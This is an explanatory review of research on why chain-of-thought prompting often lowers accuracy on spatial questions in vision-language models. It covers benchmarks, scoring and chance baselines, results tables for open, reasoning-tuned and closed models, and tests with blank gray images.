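# Chain-of-thought prompting and spatial reasoning in vision-language models: why it often fails and what fixes have been tried

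## Vision-language models, spatial questions and step-by-step prompting

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a picture shows. Some of those questions are spatial, such as which of two objects is nearer, what is to the left of an object, or how the furniture in a room is arranged. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, either because a prompt asks for it or because the model was trained to do so. Researchers developed CoT on text-only language models, where it often helps with mathematics and logic, but it often lowers accuracy on spatial questions about images, especially in open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

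### From a picture to a written answer

Most VLMs combine two existing networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. The typical encoder is the Vision Transformer, according to the survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Its attention mechanism lets each patch's vector include information from every other patch, so the vector for a patch of tabletop can also include information about the cup standing on it. The Vision Transformer also adds a code for each patch's position in the grid, because the vectors would otherwise not record where in the picture they came from.

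A language model cannot take these vectors directly because it works on tokens, the words and fragments of words in which it reads and writes text. *Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to build VLMs, describes the connector, often a small neural network, that maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's token space. This mapping can require a lot of computation because, with a simple connector, the number of visual tokens grows with the square of the image's resolution. One VLM, LLaVA-NeXT, needs 2,880 visual tokens for a single 672-pixel image.

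The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. At each step the model weighs all the earlier tokens by their relevance to the next one, so both the image and the text it has already written can influence what it writes next.

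Developers usually train the joined system on many questions and answers about images. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on examples with given answers.

The information in the vectors depends on how the encoder was trained. Most VLMs use an encoder such as CLIP, which learned to match images from the web to their captions, and captions seldom mention where things are. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found common spatial prepositions such as "under" or "left of" in only 0.2% of the captions in a very large collection. Some of these captions were ambiguous, since "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. Others described relations that were easy to guess without seeing the image, such as a house above water.

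To see what models had learned from such data, they photographed household objects in controlled positions (a dog on a table, then under it) and had models choose the caption with the right preposition. Four CLIP-type models were right 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. When the captions differed only in the object's color, the same models made no mistakes.

Those were older models that score how well a caption fits a picture, and newer models handle simple left/right questions much better. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open VLM, on 151 left/right photographs, and it answered 91% correctly without written reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute a more persistent difficulty with 3D relations to the encoder's training, which favors agreement with language over accurate geometry, and to the flat input images.

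### Kinds of spatial question

A spatial question asks about the position, distance or direction of things in a scene. The simplest kind concerns left and right, or above and below, as the viewer sees them, such as whether the flowers are to the left or right of the plate of mandarins. *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such relations two-dimensional, because the positions of boxes drawn around the objects in the picture are enough to answer the question.

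Depth order is harder because a photograph does not record depth directly, so a viewer has to infer it from cues. Occlusion, where one object partly covers another, shows which is nearer. Size and height in the frame are weaker cues. Things lower in a photograph are usually closer, because the ground recedes upward toward the horizon, but there are many exceptions. When asked whether the fruit on the ground or the white pickup truck was closer to the camera, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrongly chose the fruit, saying that it looked larger and more detailed.

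Relative-distance questions ask which of two objects is closer to a third, for example whether the chair or the lamp is closer to the door. The answer depends on distances in the room, and two objects that nearly touch in the picture may be meters apart in depth. Tong and colleagues exclude near ties by requiring that the farthest corner of one object be closer to the third object than any corner of the other, by a set margin.

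Orientation questions ask about positions from an object's own viewpoint. Ma and colleagues show a man with a bottle of water in front of him and ask which side of him the bottle is on. If he faces the camera, his right is the picture's left, so the answer depends on which way he is facing. Liu and colleagues describe this as a choice of frame of reference, the coordinate system that gives words like "left" their meaning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model that writes out its reasoning, located the man and the bottle and worked out that he was facing the viewer, but it answered "left" when the correct answer was "right".

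The last main kind of question concerns a layout that no single image shows in full. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, give a model several photographs of one scene and ask, for instance, what stands behind the plant as seen from the second photograph, when the relevant objects are visible only in the others. Video poses the same problem, with the layout spread over time. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, show a model a recorded walk through a room and then ask how many cabinets it contains, or how many meters separate the keyboard from the TV. The answer in meters is a quantity rather than a category such as "left of" or "behind", which changes how it can be scored.

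### Five benchmarks and what a score means

Five benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with known answers, recur in research on spatial reasoning. Besides those already mentioned, there is BLINK (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which consists of visual tasks that people solve almost instantly and for which a verbal description of the image is little help.

| Benchmark | Source | Size | Spatial questions |
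|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | Tong and colleagues | 2,638 questions on single images | Left/right and above/below, depth order, relative distance; also counting |
| BLINK | Fu and colleagues | 3,807 questions in 14 tasks | Which of two marked points is nearer, whether a stated relation holds, which way the camera moved between two views |
| 3DSRBench | Ma and colleagues | 2,772 hand-annotated questions | Height, location (including depth order), orientation, relations among several objects |
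| VSI-Bench | Yang and colleagues | Over 5,000 questions on 288 indoor videos | Layout, measurements, order in which objects appear |
| MindCube | Wang and colleagues | 21,154 questions on groups of photographs | Layout across views, including imagined turns and other viewpoints |

Most of these questions are multiple choice, so a score means little without chance accuracy, the average score from blind guessing. Chance is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A model that scores 55% on a two-option task has extracted very little from the images, but the same score on a four-option task is more than double chance. Chance can also vary within a benchmark. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) puts it at 50% for the spatial relations in CV-Bench and 23% for the counting questions, which have four to six options. In BLINK it is 50% on the three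 spatial tasks in the table and 38% over all fourteen tasks. In MindCube it is 32%.

The scoring rule can also matter a great deal. In 3DSRBench, Ma and colleagues ask a model each question once per answer option, reordering the options each time, and give credit only if every answer is right. Guessing independently each time gives a 25% chance (1/2 × 1/2) of passing a two-option question and about a 0.4% chance ((1/4)⁴) of passing a four-option one, or 20.9% over the benchmark's mix of questions. Guessing one answer and keeping it through every reordering passes 45.8% of the time. The open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 38.1%, between the two baselines, so whether it beats chance depends on which kind of guessing it is compared with.

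For numerical questions, Yang and colleagues instead compute the relative error |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*, where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* is the model's estimate. An estimate counts as right at a threshold θ if its error is below 1 − θ, and the score is the average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If the true distance is 3 meters and the model says 4, the error is 0.33, which passes at four of the ten thresholds and scores 0.4. Random selection doesn't apply to these questions, so they also report the score from always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. When they ran the benchmark in 2024, seven of the twelve open models scored below the chance baseline.

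A model can score above chance without using the image because it has a language prior, meaning what it predicts from the words of the question alone. For example, mugs are usually on tables, and street lights are usually taller than pedestrians. Ma and colleagues try to cancel this effect by pairing images so that the same question has opposite answers. Differences between scores are in points, meaning percentage points of accuracy.

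### Asking for steps

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples with intermediate steps into a language model's prompt, and the model then wrote its own steps for new problems. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any examples. Yang and colleagues later used that sentence in their spatial tests.

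Step-by-step prompting can be expected to help because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If its answer has to be the next token, all the work must fit into the computation for that token. If the model writes intermediate results first, it can use them as input for later tokens. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add those two numbers.

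Spatial questions also seem suited to step-by-step prompting. The question about the man and the bottle splits naturally into finding him, finding the bottle, judging which way he faces and converting that into his left or right. Step-by-step prompting had also shown some benefit on other visual tasks. Yang and colleagues found that it raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, from 77.2% to 79.8% on 500 questions from a general test of video understanding. But a model uses its intermediate results as input for later steps even when they are wrong.

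Experiments on CoT compare several setups that are easy to confuse. In direct answering, the model answers without writing out any reasoning. To get a direct answer, Zhang appends "Answer: (" to the question and takes whichever option letter the model rates as more probable. For CoT prompting, he adds "Let's think step by step.", lets the model write up to 512 tokens, and then reads off the answer in the same way, so the main difference is the written text. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) instead instruct the model to put its thinking in one marked block and its final answer in another.

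Developers make a reasoning-tuned model by further training an existing model, called the base model, to write long reasoning before answering. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and training reinforces those that reach a correct, checkable answer. Kancheti and colleagues tested eight open reasoning-tuned models that all descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has seven billion parameters, so they could compare each with that model.

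Researchers can ask a reasoning-tuned model for only an answer, or an ordinary model for steps, so the effects of prompting and training need separate comparisons. Worse performance under a step-by-step prompt is not by itself evidence that training a model to reason did harm. The length of the reasoning also varies. Kancheti and colleagues counted about 350 characters in a typical response from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and about 3,600 from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

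### An example: "Is K behind F?"

Many of Zhang's test images contain only two overlapping shapes. For example, a square, F, might cover a corner of a hexagon, K. The question would be "Is K behind F?", with the options (A) Yes and (B) No.

When asked to answer directly, the model outputs only the letter A. With a step-by-step prompt, it might write: "The two shapes overlap. The outline of F is complete, while the outline of K stops where it meets F. So F is in front of K. The answer is (A)."

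The written version takes three steps. The model has to identify from the visual tokens which outline is interrupted, put that into words as "F is in front of K", and then match this relation to a question that names the shapes in the opposite order and uses the opposite preposition. People find the last step trivial, but some models often get it wrong.

If the picture is redrawn with K on top and nothing else changes, the correct answer to the same question becomes No. Only the overlap distinguishes the two cases, so the wording of the question doesn't help. Zhang builds hundreds of such pairs, which he calls twins, and measures how often a model's answer changes when the image does.

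## What step-by-step prompting does to accuracy on spatial questions

Asking an open VLM to reason step by step usually lowers its accuracy on spatial questions by a few points, with the largest losses on questions about depth. Accuracy rises on some questions about height and orientation, and models trained to reason often gain accuracy on questions that combine observations from different parts of a video. The leading closed models of late 2026 show no clear loss on still images, and some improve greatly with extra reasoning on interactive puzzles.

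In December 2024, tests on VSI-Bench showed that CoT prompting lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, although it had helped the model on general video questions. Later models have not shown a clear drop. When Zhang ran six open models on VSI-Bench in 2026, CoT changed their scores by an average of −0.6 points, which he could not distinguish from no effect. On a small version of MindCube, the average change was +0.1.

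### Thirteen benchmarks under two prompts

The broadest comparison comes from Kancheti and colleagues, who used thirteen multiple-choice benchmarks. Seven, including BLINK and the 2D half of CV-Bench, mostly concern positions within a single picture. The other six, including 3DSRBench, MindCube and the 3D half of CV-Bench, involve depth, several views or motion. The preprint lists seventeen models and the published version twenty-one, because the later count includes all five GPT models they tested instead of only GPT-4o.

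Each model answered under two prompts. The plain prompt briefly told it to act as a spatial-reasoning assistant and solve the user's question, and the CoT prompt also told it to think first. The plain prompt did not forbid reasoning, so it is a looser form of direct answering than Zhang's. A separate text-only model matched each response to one of the answer options, and responses with no clear choice counted as wrong.

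Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.68% with the plain prompt and 59.68% with CoT, and it did worse with CoT on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. The largest losses were 7.7 points on the 3D half of CV-Bench, 6.0 on RealWorldQA (everyday photographs), and 4.8 on OmniSpatial (a broad spatial test). It gained 1.7 points on 3DSRBench and 0.6 on MMSI-Bench, whose questions each involve several images.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | CoT prompt (%) | Change (points) |
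|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07 | 65.43 | −0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.09 |

All eight open models in the table did worse with CoT, and the larger models lost about as much as the smaller ones. Kancheti and colleagues report an average loss of 3 points, but the eight differences in the table average 2.3.

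The rows for InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B carry little information because both models scored close to chance under both prompts and had little accuracy to lose. Random guessing would average 38.83% across the thirteen benchmarks. InternVL3-8B's low scores probably come from something in the set-up. It scored only 57% on the 3D half of CV-Bench here, whereas Zhang measured 85.5% for the same model on the depth questions in that half.

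InternVL3.5-38B has the biggest accuracy drop in the table, mostly because of two benchmarks that use several images per question. Its score fell from 47.1% to 31.4% on MindCube and from 30.6% to 12.7% on MMSI-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.7% on MMSI-Bench when a blank gray image replaced the real ones. InternVL3.5-38B's score was about half that, which suggests that many of its responses never reached a usable answer, rather than reaching a wrong one.

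### Reasoning-tuned models against their base model

Training a model to reason could in principle remove the accuracy loss, since the model would have practiced writing the kind of text the prompt calls for. Kancheti and colleagues gave each of the eight models descended from Qwen2.5-VL-7B the CoT prompt its developers had used in training, and then the plain prompt.

| Reasoning-tuned model | Own CoT prompt (%) | Plain prompt (%) | CoT score minus base model's 62.68% |
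|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 62.85 | +0.58 |
| ThinkLite | 62.61 | 62.74 | −0.07 |
| GThinker | 62.52 | 39.38 | −0.16 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11 | 62.60 | −1.57 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99 | 62.18 | −1.69 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 60.68 | 62.52 | −2.00 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86 | 59.60 | −3.82 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88 | 47.84 | −15.80 |

Seven of the eight models scored below the base model, the result Kancheti and colleagues emphasize, but two of the gaps are too small to mean much. The overall average gives every benchmark equal weight, and one of them, V\*Bench, has only 191 questions. Four more correct answers there would have closed GThinker's gap. Kancheti and colleagues ran the open models three times, always taking the most probable next token, so the small variation between runs does not show how much the scores would change with different questions.

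The base model scored 62.68% without the CoT prompt and 59.68% with it. Six of the eight reasoning-tuned models beat the 59.68% score. Reasoning training therefore seems to have recovered most of the accuracy the base model lost with step-by-step prompting, but it did not make written reasoning more accurate than the base model's answers without the CoT prompt.

Six of the eight models also did better with the plain prompt, by 0.13 to 1.84 points. GThinker's score fell by 23 points because of a formatting failure. When asked which of two items was larger, for example, it produced a stray marker followed by blank lines until it reached the length limit. Its score of 39.38% therefore does not measure how well it answers directly, and the drop is not evidence that reasoning improves its accuracy by 23 points.

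Spatial training did not reliably help either. The developers of ViGoRL-Spatial trained it on 32,000 questions from SAT, a dataset about spatial relations and motion. It nevertheless scored 58.4% on SAT's real-image questions, where the base model scored 63.1%. (That test has only 150 questions, so the gap amounts to about seven of them.)

The averages hide one consistent gain, on MindCube's multi-view questions. Six of the eight reasoning-tuned models beat the base model there, TreeVGR by 9.1 points. But CoT prompting alone lowered scores on these questions for six of the eight models in the first table.

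### Depth loses, height gains

Zhang's experiments separate the kinds of question more finely. All his questions have two options, and he calls a change significant when its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. His main pool has 2,850 questions from CV-Bench and from drawings of simple shapes. A second pool has 767 questions about photographs from BLINK and 3DSRBench. The table gives accuracy with direct answering and then with CoT.

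| Model | Main pool | Second pool | BLINK relative depth | 3DSRBench height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 → 71.5 | 59.2 → 59.1 | 66.1 → 55.6 | 47 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 → 82.1 | 65.6 → 62.5 | 82.3 → 71.0 | 51 → 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 → 87.6 | 70.7 → 70.1 | 87.9 → 83.1 | 53 → 65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 → 84.5 | 67.4 → 68.7 | 80.6 → 76.6 | 52 → 69 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 → 85.8 | 66.0 → 66.2 | 78.2 → 75.0 | 54 → 60 |
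| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 → 67.2 | 58.9 → 59.2 | 74.2 → 68.5 | 48 → 56 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 → 72.8 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 66.1 → 55.6 | 54 → 57 |

On the main pool, CoT significantly lowered the accuracy of five of these seven models. It also significantly lowered the accuracy of an eighth, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from 92.8% to 91.4%. Of the other two of the seven, Molmo-7B-D had a loss that was not significant, and InternVL3.5-8B gained accuracy.

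Much of this loss comes from 500 drawings in which one shape overlaps another. The shape in front is always the larger one, so a model can answer correctly by picking the larger shape. On the 431 drawings with a clearly visible overlap, CoT lowered the accuracy of five of the seven models by between 8 and 26 points. Without the drawings, only three of the eight models lose accuracy significantly and one gains. Zhang treats these drawings as a stress test, and they provide little evidence of how often CoT would hurt on ordinary pictures.

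On the second pool, the net change ranged from −3.1 to +1.3 points and was not significant for any model. Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others. Averaged over the eight models, CoT lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on BLINK's relative-depth questions and by 4.4 on its questions about whether a stated relation holds. It raised accuracy on 3DSRBench's questions about which object is higher (by 8.6 points), whether one object is above another (5.4), and what is on an object's left (3.5).

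On the left-side questions, the seven models in the table scored between 28% and 41% with direct answering and between 31% and 49% with CoT, so even the best result was below the 50% expected by chance. The height gains are more substantial, since InternVL3-8B went from near chance to 69%.

Accuracy on a task can also change little overall even when many individual answers change. On 600 depth questions from CV-Bench, CoT turned 74 of Molmo-7B-D's correct answers into wrong ones and 92 of its wrong answers into correct ones. Its accuracy rose by only 3 points, though about a quarter of its answers changed. On the same questions, Phi-3.5-Vision lost 210 correct answers and gained 72, so its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 53.3%.

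Other work supports the idea that orientation is one of the few spatial skills that CoT helps with. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world scenes, with an average of 21 objects per image, more than half of them partly hidden. They report that CoT prompting gave little benefit across models and often reduced accuracy, and that orientation was the only one of their six categories with consistent gains. Asking a model to review and correct its reasoning brought modest further improvements on multiple-choice questions about geometry and depth, but not when the answers were open-ended.

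### Questions that depend on memory

Video is difficult in a different way, because the relevant object may be out of view when the question is asked. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,680 questions about long videos, filmed mostly by someone moving through a place. The model sees only the part of the video before the question, sampled as 128 frames. The paper compares nine models with their thinking mode on and off, which tests trained reasoning, not a CoT prompt.

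Thinking changed overall accuracy by −2.5 to +6.7 points, with an average of +1.2. The effect depended on whether the evidence was still in view. When the answer was visible in the current view, as with the distance to an object in front of the camera, thinking lowered accuracy in six of the nine models, by 1.0 point on average. When the evidence had left the view, as with the order in which the camera visited several places, thinking raised accuracy in eight of the nine, by 3.9 points on average. Results varied by model on questions that require a map of the whole explored area. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B each gained 10.0 points, while Qwen3-VL-4B lost 4.3.

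This fits the MindCube result for reasoning-tuned models. Writing may help a model keep track of facts from several views, and a question about one visible scene involves fewer facts to track. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, and changes of a point or two on a single model could easily be noise. Model size does not explain the gains, since Qwen3.5-9B gained more than Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B lost 1.3 points.

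### Larger models on a balanced test

Zhang also built 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes in which neither size nor height on the page predicts which shape is in front, so a model has to read the overlap itself. The models that already did this well lost accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96.3% to 90.3% and Molmo-7B-D from 88.2% to 75.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B started lower and lost only 1.6 points, so the larger version was no less affected.

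Models that read the overlap poorly had more room to improve. InternVL3.5-38B scored 64.2% when answering directly and gained 11.6 points with CoT. Its direct answers usually picked the lower shape as the nearer one, a rule that fails half the time on this test, and writing out its reasoning weakened that habit. But a low direct score did not guarantee a gain. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the same habit and scored 61.7% directly, but lost 5.6 points with CoT.

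Two reasoning-tuned models from other developers also improved. MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking both scored 73.9% when answering directly. Their native reasoning added 5.7 and 8.2 points, respectively, and a short CoT prompt added 3.2 and 7.1. They are the clearest counterexamples to the general claim that reasoning training hurts spatial accuracy. Whether a model gains depends largely on how accurate its written spatial statements are compared with its direct answers, which a later section examines.

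### Closed models

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting changed the average accuracy of the five GPT models that Kancheti and colleagues tested by at most 1.23 points. GPT-4o gained 0.50 points with CoT, GPT-4.1-mini gained 0.39 and GPT-5-mini gained 0.08. GPT-5 lost 0.65 and GPT-5-nano lost 1.23.

The two losses are probably understated, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano sometimes declined to answer under the CoT prompt, and Kancheti and colleagues computed accuracy only over the questions each model answered. GPT-5's scores on MMSI-Bench, 31.0% with CoT and 26.1% without, therefore cover different sets of questions. Counting refusals as wrong would have lowered the CoT averages. On MindCube, both models lost much more. GPT-5 fell from 42.8% to 35.7% and GPT-5-nano from 27.7% to 18.4%.

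Simple tests no longer distinguish newer closed models from one another. Five of six scored at least 99% on Zhang's standard drawings of overlapping shapes, so he made a harder set of 576 questions with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and distracting shapes. Open models score near chance on this set.

For this set he measured sensitivity, written *d*′, which separates a model's ability to tell two cases apart from its preference for one answer. The formula is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is how often the model's answer puts the named shape in front when it is in front, and *F* is how often it does so when the shape is behind. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that ignores the picture scores 0, however strongly it prefers one answer. A model that is right 91.3% of the time in both cases scores about 2.7.

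| Closed model | Direct accuracy (%) | *d*′, direct at lowest reasoning setting | *d*′, direct at default setting | *d*′, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7 | not available | 3.66 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.3 | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| HY4 | 67.9 | not available | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.1 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

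Chain-of-thought prompting did not significantly lower sensitivity in any of the six models, and it significantly raised GPT-6 Astra's. On BLINK's depth and relation questions, the same models' scores changed by at most about 4 points in either direction, and each set had fewer than 150 questions.

These figures compare hidden reasoning alone with hidden reasoning followed by visible steps, because closed models often reason in hidden text before they reply. At the default setting, between 52% and 100% of Zhang's direct calls did so, depending on the model and the test. Only Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stopped reasoning completely at their lowest setting. Switching hidden reasoning on lowered *d*′ by 0.26 for Qwen3.8-Max and raised it by 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and both changes were narrowly significant. Neither model showed a significant difference between visible CoT and the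 lowest setting.

### More reasoning effort

Many recent models let the user choose how long they reason, which gives another way to test whether reasoning helps. *Thinking in Structures* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with SSI-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions in which a model must rank parts of real structures such as roofs, bridges and towers, for instance by their height above the ground. An answer is correct only if the whole order is right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.1% at its low reasoning setting and 29.5% at its high one. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 20.6% in its ordinary version and 22.5% in its thinking version.

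These gains amount to 24 and 19 questions, few enough that chance could account for them. They also barely narrow the gap to people, who score 91.6%. Random ranking scores 12.85%. High effort helped Gemini 3 Pro on several tasks with a single picture, such as judging a beam's angle to the ground, but gave mixed or worse results when the model had to match parts across two photographs or compare volumes. Accuracy peaked at a moderate length of reasoning and fell for the longest responses, though the extra length may not have caused the decline, because a model is also likely to write more when a question is hard.

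Interactive tasks give the largest gains in this literature. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, built 125 spatial puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. A model solves them by clicking and dragging in a browser, with a new screenshot after each action. They ran four models at every available effort level:

| Model | Success rates across effort levels (%) |
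|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6 to 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8 to 52.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2 to 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.6 to 33.6 |

The first three models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's score barely changed. Each model played one version of each puzzle at each level, so each puzzle is worth 0.8 points. Scores also vary between versions: in separate runs on three versions at medium effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Its gain of 44.8 points is far too large to be explained by this variation, but the small changes in Gemini 3.8 Flash's score could be.

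Across ten models at roughly medium effort, unlike in comparisons of one model with itself, those that reasoned longer tended to solve fewer puzzles, with a correlation of −0.75 between success and the logarithm of reasoning length. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3, an open model, used about 24,000 and solved 32.0%. A model that reasons between actions in these puzzles receives new visual evidence each time, unlike a model answering a question about a fixed picture, so the gains from effort may not transfer to ordinary spatial questions.

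### How the prompt and the answer format affect the comparison

Small changes in setup can shift accuracy by as much as CoT does. For two of the reasoning-tuned models, Kancheti and colleagues replaced the prompt used in training with a generic CoT prompt. GThinker's average accuracy fell from 62.52% to 59.57% and Vision-G1's from 63.26% to 62.06%. Vision-G1 was the only reasoning-tuned model that had beaten the base model, and with the generic prompt it would have ended 0.6 points behind it.

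How a researcher collects the answer after the reasoning matters even more. Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral prose of the same length and had the model choose its option letter in the same reply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.3 points, more than twice what it lost with real CoT, because the filler had shifted its preference between the letters A and B. When Zhang ended the reply after the filler and collected the letter in a new turn, all eight models came within 2.3 points of direct answering. After real reasoning, the same change made a difference of less than half a point. Letter preference therefore doesn't explain most of the CoT loss in his data, but a study without this check could mistake it for a spatial error.

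A change in prompt format can lower accuracy even when the model produces no reasoning. On BLINK's depth questions, Phi-3.5-Vision wrote nothing in response to the step-by-step prompt, yet its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.5%. That loss still counts toward the CoT average.

Length limits differ widely between studies. Kancheti and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens, 64 times Zhang's limit and enough for a model to fall into long repetition. When the three Qwen3.5 thinking models failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, it was typically because they had used up their 32,000-token budget before giving an option letter. Two of the three still scored higher with thinking, so their scores may understate how much the reasoning helped when it finished.

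Step-by-step reasoning can raise or lower accuracy depending on whether the model picks from a list or writes its own answer. Wasi and colleagues report that models with built-in reasoning consistently beat their ordinary versions, but the paper's multiple-choice results are mixed. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.3% to 52.9%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 52.5% to 43.4%. On the open-ended version of the same questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 30.4% with thinking and 27.4% without.

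## Answering from expectation, and losing sight of the image

Written reasoning could make a model rely less on the image in two ways. The text may drift toward what is usually true, so that the model answers from its language prior. The model may also attend less to the image as its own text grows, which researchers call visual forgetting. There is evidence for both, but neither seems to explain most of the accuracy lost with short step-by-step prompts.

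### Questions about a blank image

Kancheti and colleagues tested for language priors by replacing every image in their thirteen benchmarks with a plain gray one of the same size. A gray image contains no evidence, so a model that scores above the 38.83% expected from guessing must be using general knowledge or the wording of the questions and options. In a second version, they added the option "Cannot determine from the image" and counted only that option as correct.

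| Model | Accuracy on gray images (%) | Chose "cannot determine" when offered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain prompt | 38.59 | 76.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT prompt | 37.45 | 43.40 |
| VL-Rethinker | 41.26 | 47.73 |
| ThinkLite | 42.48 | 36.00 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 43.18 | 30.95 |
| Vision-G1 | 44.46 | 25.28 |
| TreeVGR | 41.91 | 11.35 |
| R1-Onevision | 28.10 | 11.22 |
| Vision-R1 | 41.15 | 7.29 |
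| GThinker | 44.17 | 5.55 |

Seven of the eight reasoning-tuned models beat guessing on gray images, but only by 2.3 to 5.6 points. Kancheti and colleagues treat this margin, which comes mostly from a few benchmarks, as a sign of shortcuts. On the 2D half of CV-Bench, where guessing gives about 35%, ViGoRL-Spatial scored 55.3% and GThinker 54.9% on gray images. On BLINK and VSR, no model scored more than about 2 points above guessing.

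Several reasoning-tuned models that had improved on MindCube's multi-view questions also did about as well when gray images replaced the photographs. TreeVGR, the best of them, scored 44.3% with the photographs and 42.5% without. GThinker, ViGoRL-Spatial and Vision-G1 all scored slightly higher with the gray images. Much of these models' lead over the base model therefore seems to come from guessing the likely answer better, rather than from using the photographs better.

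Some of the gray-image scores reflect whether a model answered at all. R1-Onevision scored 11.8% on VSR, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so it must often have given no usable answer, which the scoring counts as wrong. The same probably applies to the base model on OmniSpatial, where its 15.3% is also too low to come from guessing. About two thirds of GThinker's lead over the base model on gray images comes from OmniSpatial and the 2D half of CV-Bench, and part of that lead may only show that GThinker chose an option more often.

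### Declining to answer

The "cannot determine" option produced much larger differences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time with the plain prompt and 43.40% with the CoT prompt. This is the cleanest comparison in the test because it used the same model and gray images and changed only the instruction to think first.

One question asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. ViGoRL-Spatial was shown a gray rectangle, but it wrote that the cave entrance was at the bottom of the image and the trees were higher up. It added pixel coordinates and answered "below", which is where caves usually are. The coordinates don't prove that the model examined the picture, because its developers had rewarded it for attaching them to its reasoning steps, and it evidently did so even when the image showed no objects.

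A model may also score low on this test because it tends to answer rather than abstain. ViGoRL-Spatial's training prompt tells it to pick the most relevant option when the answer is unclear, and the prompt that Kancheti and colleagues used for OmniSpatial forbids replying that there is insufficient information. Reinforcement learning on questions that always have a correct answer also never rewards a model for declining to answer.

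Prompt wording can't explain the whole pattern. ViGoRL-Spatial chose "cannot determine" more often than five of the other seven reasoning-tuned models, despite its instructions. GThinker chose that option least often, even though its prompt asks it to verify that the visual cues support its reasoning. Reluctance to abstain would explain the choice of "below" as a best guess, but not the description of a cave.

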